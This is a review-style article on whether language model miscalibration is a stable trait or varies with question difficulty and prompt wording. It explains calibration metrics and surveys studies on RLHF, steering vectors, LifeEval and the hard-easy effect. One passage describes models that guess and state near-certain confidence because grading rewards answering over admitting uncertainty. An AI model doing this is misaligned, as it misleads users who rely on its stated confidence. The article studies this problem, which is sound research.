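# Is language model miscalibration a stable trait or a product of framing and salience?

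## Calibration, and what a stable bias would look like

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text one word or word fragment at a time. It can answer a question and also state how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. Language models are often miscalibrated, and researchers most often report that the stated probabilities are too high.

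Miscalibration matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence scores to decide which answers to check, and how to correct for it depends on its cause. One view treats overconfidence as a general disposition of the model, like a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. Another holds that the error varies with difficulty, with too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). A third holds that the direction of the error depends on the wording of the request and the cues that stand out in it.

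### The same confidence, two opposite errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is 90 − 80 = +10 percentage points, so the model is overconfident. It then answers 100 easier questions, again with 90% confidence in each, and gets 96 right. The gap is now −6 points, so the model is underconfident.

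The model gave the same confidence number 200 times, while only the questions changed. It would have looked overconfident to a tester who saw only the harder set and underconfident to one who saw only the easier set.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The signed gap of +9 points is an average across question sets, and the gap was sometimes negative.

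### Four measures and their blind spots

Let $p_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ answers the signed gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i).$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the only one of the four measures here that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but opposite errors can cancel out. If a model gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 50 at 90% and gets 35 right, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%. The gap is zero, even though the stated confidence was off by 20 points in each group.

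Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this case. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The ECE is never smaller than the absolute signed gap, and the two are equal when all bins err in the same direction. Because of the absolute value, an ECE of 0.10 is compatible with overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It is also blind to whether confidence carries any information about particular answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system which guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE.

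The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score (BS) is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) splits the score into three terms using the Murphy decomposition, a standard method, in which BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared miscalibration, resolution is how well the stated probabilities separate groups with different outcome rates, and uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide. In the worked example, the Brier score falls from 0.170 on the harder set to 0.042 on the easier one, but most of the fall is in the uncertainty term, which drops from 0.160 to 0.038 because nearly all the easier answers are right.

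Discrimination, measured by the AUROC (the area under a curve that engineers first used for radar detection), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

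| 100 answers | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set: all at 90%, 80 right | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| Easier set: all at 90%, 96 right | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.50 |
| Crossed set: 50 at 70% with 45 right, 50 at 90% with 35 right | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.34 |

The AUROC also partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own thinking. They describe a study in which the AUROC and a measure that corrects for task ability ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. The signed gap therefore has to be the main measure of the direction of miscalibration, with the other measures reported beside it.

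### Two ways to read confidence

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked. A prompt in the style that Tian and colleagues tested might run:

> Answer the question as briefly as you can. On a new line, give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that your answer is correct. Question: Which city is the capital of Australia?

Token confidence comes from the model's output distribution. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a researcher with access to those probabilities can look up the ones that belong to the answer. The prompt needs no mention of confidence:

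> Question: Which city is the capital of Australia? Answer:

If the model splits "Canberra" into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a common way to combine them is the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85, which keeps long answers from scoring low just for their length. A variant shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed to estimate the model's probability.

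A model's verbalized confidence can differ from the confidence estimated from its samples or token probabilities, and neither is reliably better calibrated. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia questions and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 for verbalized confidence and 0.140 for the sampled estimate. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the reverse for exam questions in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal.

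The token confidence of an answer can change with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had given on four datasets and measured the token probabilities of those answers after different prompts, so accuracy stayed fixed. After the bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had produced the answers, it was 0.732, and above accuracy in all 20.

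Written reasoning causes a different distortion. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare both readings against correctness, but found that once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer must be C, the final token probability of C is inflated and largely measures whether the model will repeat itself.

A confidence figure therefore describes a model under a particular elicitation protocol, which consists of the wording, response scale, format, context and scoring rule used to get the figure.

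### Three quantities that share the name "overconfidence"

The worked example concerns whether the answers a model picks are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Psychologists divide overconfidence of this kind further, into overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) and overprecision (being too certain of what you believe). Michael and colleagues point out that asking for confidence item by item cannot separate the two, since they coincide on a single item.

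In event forecasts, by contrast, the model gives the probability that something will happen, and overconfidence means that the forecasts lie too far from 50% in either direction. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time and, equally often, 10% for events that happen 20% of the time. The mean forecast is 50% and half the events happen, so the plain signed gap is zero. Applied to forecasts of "yes", that gap measures only a lean towards "yes". Measuring the overconfidence requires folding the scale, so that 10% for "yes" counts as 90% for "no". The folded forecasts have a mean confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, which gives the same +10 points as before.

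Forecasters also use a calibration slope, found by regressing outcomes on the log-odds of the forecast, log(p/(1 − p)). A slope of 1 means the forecasts are as extreme as they should be, while a lower slope means they are too extreme and a higher one means they are not extreme enough. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian football, found a slope of 0.995 for its statistical model and 1.103 for the betting market. The market's forecasts were slightly underconfident but still better than the model's, because they distinguished more sharply between matches.

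The results in Nel's (2025) *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* suggest how easily a model's confidence in its own answer can be confused with its forecast of an event. Nel gave five leading models of the time 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, asked for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of "yes", and found all five overconfident. GPT-5.2-XHigh had the worst ECE, at 0.395. But it gave a number below 50 only once, and only 40% of the events happened. If its numbers had meant the probability of "yes", it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. Its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it probably often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in that "no". Read this way, the model is still overconfident, but its average confidence of 80.1% exceeds its accuracy by 15 points, a much smaller gap than the ECE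 suggests.

Other work on forecasts finds the opposite error. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on an investment firm's forecasting system, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe models that hedge, often forecasting 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85. They suspect that training on human preference ratings causes this, and they correct the forecasts by multiplying the log-odds by a constant above 1. With a constant of √3, 0.60 becomes 0.67. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to its own averaged forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. So hedging is not a fixed property of model forecasts either.

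Updating, the movement of a belief when new evidence arrives, is the remaining quantity. The yardstick is Bayes' theorem, which fixes how far the odds between two hypotheses should move:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is the change in the log-odds after evidence $x$, and the right side is the strength of that evidence. If $x$ is four times as likely under $c_1$ as under $c_2$, a 50% belief in $c_1$ should rise to 80%. A model that goes to 90% has overreacted, and one that stops at 65% has moved less than half as far as it should in log-odds.

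Results here also point both ways. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities to compare the two sides of this equation in models of up to about 14 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Every model updated too little. In the ten models with reported figures, the observed change was 0.30 to 0.48 times the expected change. They suspect that part of the shortfall arose because their evidence sentences were much less probable as text than the names of the hypotheses. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing experiments overreacted to new data. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), advice against a model's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' theorem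 allows, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

A finding about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. For example, a model can start at 90% where 70% would be right, shift its odds by the correct amount on each new fact, and remain overconfident throughout. The starting point also limits how much updating a test can measure. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) shows that a model that already assigns 90% to the true outcome can rise by at most ten percentage points, however well it handles evidence.

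### Three senses of "stable"

In the strictest sense, a stable bias has **the same sign in every condition**. An overconfident model would be overconfident on hard and easy questions, in medicine and in trivia, and whatever the prompt, though the size of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy could vary. People usually seem to mean this when they call a model overconfident without qualification. It is also the easiest claim to refute, since one well-measured exception is enough.

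**The same ranking of models across conditions** is a weaker requirement. Suppose model A has a gap of +12 points on hard questions and −2 on easy ones, while model B has +5 and −9. Both gaps change sign, but A is more confident relative to its accuracy than B in both conditions. Personality traits in people work much like this. A talkative person says little at a funeral, but still more than the other mourners. A buyer could use a stable ranking to see which model tends to be more confident relative to its accuracy, but not to judge whether a given 90% is too high. The ranking has to use the signed gap, because ECE ignores the sign and could rank an underconfident model next to an overconfident one. There is little evidence on whether such rankings hold across subjects. Liu and colleagues found only early results, which suggest that how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness varies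 by domain, even after controlling for task ability.

In the loosest sense, a stable bias is **the same rule linking confidence to circumstances**. The model in the worked example states 90% confidence on every question, so its signed gap is always 90 minus its accuracy, which changes sign once accuracy passes 90%. Michael and colleagues estimated something close to such a rule for each model they tested. They asked for a person's age at death, to within a stated number of years, used actuarial tables to compute how hard each question was, and regressed overconfidence on difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3 the coefficient was 0.996, so each extra point of difficulty added about a point of overconfidence because stated confidence barely changed. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.053, so stated confidence fell by nearly as much as difficulty rose.

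A coefficient of this kind describes a stable property only if it recurs on other tasks and under other prompts. Some rule will fit any set of results if it can depend on enough circumstances, so a rule counts as stable when researchers fit it in one set of conditions and it predicts the gap in another. The rule may involve wording as well as difficulty. For example, a phrase that always raised confidence by five points would also be a regularity. To test any of the three senses, researchers need a separate measurement for each combination of model, question set and prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes this approach and treats calibration as a property of that combination, not of the model alone.

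### What counts as a reversal

A reversal occurs when the signed gap changes sign between two conditions by more than sampling error. A fall from +15 points to +3 doesn't count, because the model is overconfident in both conditions. A rise in ECE doesn't count either.

Accounting for sampling error rules out some apparent flips. Kim and Kang studied which of the two readings of confidence is better, rather than the direction of the error, and counted a flip as settled only when the 95% interval excluded zero in both conditions. Judged by AUROC, 13 of their 20 comparisons flipped on the raw averages, and 8 passed this test. For the signed gap, the same standard requires one interval to be wholly above zero and the other wholly below. The worked example narrowly passes. With 100 questions in each set, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method for proportions) run from about +3 to +19 points on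 the harder set and from about −8 to just below zero on the easier one. With 25 questions in each set and the same percentages, both intervals would include zero, and the change from +10 to −6 could be due to chance.

Both conditions must also measure the same quantity in the same way. If a model's verbalized confidence is too high on trivia and its token confidence is too low on law, the sign of the bias has changed, but so have the subject and the method of measuring confidence, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

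## The view that overconfidence is a general disposition

The way companies train models could plausibly make them generally overconfident. Experiments that reword the request or examine a model's internal workings give this view some support.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Early work was fairly hopeful. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced measuring a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to "True". A year later, Tian and colleagues cited several studies in which models trained only to predict text had well-calibrated token probabilities. Further training on human ratings seemed to make those probabilities less calibrated, so Tian and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were better calibrated when they wrote out their confidence as a number. They usually were, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

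*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared several ways of asking models for their confidence and found that miscalibration persisted across them. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite it among the evidence that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale regardless of how well they perform. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

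Such a model would be overconfident on nearly every test researchers were likely to run, and its overconfidence would be very close to a fixed disposition.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show that stated confidence can change little even when questions get much harder. They tested 11 models, from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The models were most accurate on SciQ, a set of science questions, and least accurate on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points between the two. The average ECE of verbalized confidence was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. This 46-point rise nearly matches the fall in accuracy, as one would expect if the models stated much the same high confidence on both.

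### Training that rewards assurance

Companies usually train a model first to predict text, which produces a base model, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. If the raters prefer answers that sound confident, or the second model scores such answers higher, training will push the first model to sound confident on every topic at once. This could well produce a general disposition to overconfidence.

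*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF can worsen verbalized overconfidence and that RLHF-tuned models are often more overconfident than their base versions. Miao and Ungar's figures partly support this. The tuned versions of the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated a mean confidence of about 88%, while their base versions never averaged more than 67% and 52%, respectively, in any test. Mistral-7B showed no clear rise, averaging 63% after tuning and up to 65% before.

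Tuning can raise accuracy as well as confidence, so these confidence levels do not show how much of the rise was unwarranted. Tuning usually combines preference ratings with worked examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which would help show which stage is responsible.

A more awkward problem is that researchers also blame the same training for underconfidence. Alur and colleagues suspected that it makes models hedge their forecasts too close to 50%. Raters might well prefer confident answers about facts and cautious ones about the future. If so, training would have taught the model a different habit for each kind of question, and "overconfident" would poorly describe the model as a whole.

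The other proposed cause is grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while declining scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would score better on average than declining only when $p - 3(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 75\%$. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would leave the main incentive in place.

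Their argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model then reports 95% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a guess gets the same marks whether the model reports 20% or 95%. Explaining overconfidence requires the further assumption that a model trained to answer in every case also learns to sound certain. That is plausible, since most confident answers in its training would have been worth giving.

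### Does the gap survive a rewording?

A general disposition should persist when the question is asked differently. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested this on five small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The models answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, under several versions of the prompt. A follow-up message then either told the model to give its confidence as a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0 or asked "How confident are you in your answer?" and requested a percentage.

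All five models were overconfident under both requests. The signed gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over the prompts that produced enough readable numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, decimal request | Gap, percentage request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | +78 | +77 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | +71 | +70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | +67 | +65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | +61 | +70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | +60 | +32 |

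The order of the models also barely changed, with only Qwen and Phi swapping places, so this test provides some support for a stable ranking as well as a stable sign. Llama's large drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only one of its three prompts produced enough readable percentages to count.

This is good evidence that small models don't lower their stated confidence nearly enough when they are failing, but weaker evidence of a disposition that would show up elsewhere. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right, so they would have been underconfident only if their average stated confidence had been below those figures. Ordinary rewording is unlikely to lower their confidence that far. A test on which a model scores 85% would be a much stricter test of that disposition, since an average confidence of 80% would make the model underconfident.

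Both requests also included a high example reply, "0.8" in one and "75%" in the other. These examples can't account for the whole gap, since most of the models averaged around 90% or more on the decimal request, but a request with a low example would have made a better test.

On the four easier question sets, the audit mainly compares the ECE of verbalized confidence with that of token confidence. Neither was always lower, but this doesn't show that the models became underconfident. The audit nevertheless concludes that overconfidence is "task-dependent rather than a single global model property".

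Larger commercial models have been tested less thoroughly. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a study of web search since updated with tests from August 2026, asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence on 100 factual questions, using two wordings. One told the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany its answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model and whether it could search the web.

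The wordings are almost identical, so one might have expected a higher correlation than 0.85, which means that about 28% of the variation in one set of scores has no linear relation to the other. A larger problem is that correlation doesn't measure the level of confidence. If the second wording had lowered every score by 15 points, the correlation would have been 1, but a signed gap of +10 would have become −5. The check does show that questions with high confidence under one wording tended to have high confidence under the other, but a model could pass it without having a consistent bias.

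Xia and colleagues measured how much the confidence scores themselves changed when the prompt was reworded. In one experiment they varied the instruction to answer, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". In the other they varied the request for confidence, using seven versions that changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". For each question they took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across versions. They then averaged these deviations over questions and subtracted the average from 1, so a value of 1 means that confidence never changed.

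Verbalized confidence scored 0.986 when the answer instruction varied and 0.913 when the confidence request varied. This corresponds to a typical spread of 1.4 points in the first case and 8.7 in the second, about six times as large. Some of the increase comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost Certain" counted as 0.95, so a model that always picked the top of the scale would be recorded as five points less confident with phrases than with numbers. But the result suggests that testers who vary only the question prompt, as many do, will make stated confidence look more stable than it is.

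An average can also hide large swings in confidence on particular questions. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten answer instructions, but it stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. On 100 trivia questions and two model families, the confidence scores moved by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average. If a user had accepted every answer with at least 80% confidence and checked the rest, changing the prompt would have changed 4% to 9% of those decisions.

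Changes of this size would barely affect a 60-point gap, so a disposition towards overconfidence can look very robust on hard questions, where the gap is very large. The same changes could reverse a five-point gap on questions where the model is nearly calibrated. But these are changes in individual scores, and the average changes less when some rise and others fall.

### What happens inside the model

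Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, can look for the source of its overconfidence. If the same parts of the network raised stated confidence on every subject, that would favour a general disposition over something specific to one set of questions.

Zhao and colleagues looked for such parts in two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation, changing only the wrong answer to the correct one. They compared the model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones in the two versions.

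They focused on cases in which the model had been confidently wrong and became much less confident once the correct answer replaced its own. They traced the drop to a fairly small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Eight of the ten highest-ranked components in Qwen, and seven of the ten in Llama, appeared in the top ten on all three datasets. Disabling the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

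They also reduced the overconfidence by subtracting a fixed pattern from the activations of those ten components. On PopQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. They conclude that a stable mechanism inside the model drives verbalized overconfidence and may impose high confidence by default.

This is the best internal evidence for the view, though the selection of cases limits it. Zhao and colleagues searched among wrong answers with inflated confidence, so they could find out what inflates confidence but not how general the inflation is. Their correction also worked less evenly than it would if the bias were constant. At its best settings, it cut ECE by at least 78% on PopQA and another set of open questions, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it cut ECE by only about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

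Miao and Ungar asked whether a model's activations contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families on four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They had each model answer every question 50 times and measured how often it was right. They then fitted a linear formula to predict this success rate from the model's activations before it had written anything, using a prompt that didn't mention confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

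A second formula predicted the confidence the model would state. Each formula gives a weight to every activation, and these weights define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar calculated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Two random directions in so large a space would also be nearly at right angles, so the low cosine means only that the two formulas have almost nothing in common. To check for a weaker link, Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76° to 80°, against about 79° for random groups. They conclude that overconfidence is a failure to use information the model already has. On this account, the model's stated confidence depends largely on something other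 than its best internal estimate of its accuracy.

They then tested whether the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. They built a "steering vector" from the difference between activations when the model stated high and low confidence, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was giving its rating. A vector built only from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on the other three datasets. Between the strongest downward and strongest upward steering, mean stated confidence rose by 70 to 78 points in Llama and Mistral, and by 10 to 12 points in Qwen. Vectors from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the tuned versions.

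### A trait, or a control that prompts can also move?

The steering results show that the model uses something like a single mechanism to set its stated confidence on different subjects. That mechanism could still produce different levels of confidence on each subject, so the results don't show that the model is overconfident on all of them.

To build the vector, Miao and Ungar needed both high and low confidence on the same question, so they asked the model for a rating under 11 framings, ten of which added a note to steer it towards a certain level. They kept the questions on which some framings produced a rating above 75% and others produced one below 25%. The vector is the average difference between the high- and low-confidence cases. So the confidence direction that transfers between datasets is, by construction, one along which prompts can move the model's rating by more than 50 percentage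 points.

Miao and Ungar's notes told the model how confident to be, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary rewording would do. But the relation between confidence and accuracy also changed with a more natural difference in the task. They computed a confidence direction, the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its chances, the two directions were partly aligned in the later layers, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to give a rating and solve the problem in one reply, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar think that the effort of solving a hard problem may register as engagement and raise the model's confidence on the problems it is likely to get wrong. They haven't shown this, but a fixed trait ought to depend less on what else the model is doing.

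Miao and Ungar found that no single steering strength could calibrate all questions. One strength would have been enough if a model's confidence were always too high by about the same amount. They therefore used the internal accuracy estimate to choose a strength for each question, lowering confidence on some and raising it on others. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral.

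A better test for a trait would measure the model's position along the confidence direction without steering, using many ordinary prompts on several subjects, and compare it with actual accuracy. If the position stayed high while accuracy varied, the model would have high confidence by default. The clustering of scores near the top of the scale suggests that many small tuned models would pass this test. It is hard to say whether larger ones would, since Miao and Ungar studied no models above 8 billion parameters and warn that their results may not hold at greater scale.

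### Differences between models

The weaker kind of disposition requires only that some models are reliably more overconfident than others. To test for it, researchers would need to rank several models by overconfidence on the same questions, under the same protocol, and then check whether the ranking holds on other questions. Kale provides part of this evidence for four commercial models, on 783 factual questions about events before the models' training data ended.

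| Model | ECE without web search | ECE with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The models' ranking by calibration error changes when they can search. Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest error and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. With search, GPT-5 has the lowest and GPT-5-mini the highest. Kale says that search made all four models overconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so we can't use the table to rank them by overconfidence.

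These figures are also inconsistent, so it would be unwise to rely on them. Kale reports that GPT-5 was 90.7% accurate with search, which implies about 73 wrong answers out of 783, but another table in the study counts 131 wrong answers under the same condition. And if only 9.3% of its answers were wrong, overconfidence could add at most 0.093 to its ECE. Most of the remaining error would have to be underconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with Kale's description.

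Some tests compare models by how often they guess when they lack the answer. This rate is easier to measure than calibration and easy to mistake for it. Suppose two models each have the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and give them with 100% confidence. Model A guesses on all 40 remaining questions with 10% confidence and gets four right. Model B declines to answer 30 and guesses on ten with 90% confidence, getting one right. Model A guesses more often but is better calibrated.

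Model A guesses four times as often as Model B, but it is perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence and an accuracy of 64%. Model B is overconfident by 11.5 points on the 70 questions it answers, with a mean confidence of 98.6% and an accuracy of 87.1%, even though it looks much more careful. A buyer who wanted few wrong answers would choose B, but one who planned to use the confidence scores to decide which answers to check would be much better off with A.

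## The view that direction follows difficulty

On the difficulty view, a model's confidence falls as questions get harder, but more slowly than its accuracy does. The relationship between confidence and difficulty is stable, so the direction of the model's error depends on how hard the questions are. A tester who picks hard questions will find overconfidence, even if the same model is underconfident on easy ones.

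Psychologists have studied the hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about how well they did, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. A student who can't tell how an exam went will guess near their usual mark, which is too high after a hard exam and too low after an easy one.

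### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested whether language models show the same effect. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, but added the comparison of the ready-made question sets by difficulty afterwards. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. The table shows the average result across all eleven models for each set.

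| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic | Puzzles from the US law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.5% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
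| SAT reading | Passages from the US college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives an overall confidence of 81% and an overall accuracy of 72%. Michael and colleagues report 88% and 79%, but confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points in both cases.

The models were underconfident on the two sets they found easiest and overconfident on the rest. Difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 solved at least 95% of the 86 LSAT puzzles, and their average gap was −2 points. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45%, and their average gap was +41 points. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar split among six models answering questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones were better calibrated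 or underconfident.

Two of the eleven models fit the pattern poorly. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident on all six sets, even on SciQ, where it got 91% right. GPT-o3 was underconfident on four sets and within two points of perfect calibration on the others.

The table is also weaker evidence for the difficulty view than it looks. HaluEval's accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were true, which Michael and colleagues fixed at about half, so it doesn't measure difficulty. Among the other sets, the gap doesn't follow accuracy closely. The models were more overconfident on BoolQ than on LifeEval, although they did far better on BoolQ, so something else about the tasks must also affect the gap.

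The response format may explain some of the underconfidence. On SciQ and the SAT passages, the prompt required a probability for every option, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A model that gives each of three wrong options 3% has only 91% left for the right one, however easy the question is.

### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid these problems. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model guesses how old they will be when they die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. A larger radius makes the question easier without changing anything else.

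Official US life tables then supply the true probability that the guess falls within the radius. For a guess of $k$ years, a radius $r$, a current age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

In an invented example, a man has reached 90, and his chance of dying is 16% at 90, 18% at 91 and 20% at 92, if he reaches those ages. A guess that he will die at 91, with a radius of one year, covers all three ages. Its chance of being right is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 45%. If the model gives 60% confidence, it is overconfident by about 15 points.

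Difficulty is also calculated from the life tables. It is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right, so a question whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right has a difficulty of 0.8. Over the whole set, the best possible guesses would have had an average chance of 56.8%, and the models' guesses averaged 53.4%. The models therefore chose ages nearly as good as the best possible ones, and mainly misjudged how likely those guesses were to be right.

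At a radius of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The gap went from +24.6 points to −11.5 with the same subject, the same response scale and nearly identical wording. This is good evidence that difficulty alone can reverse the direction of the error, at least on this task.

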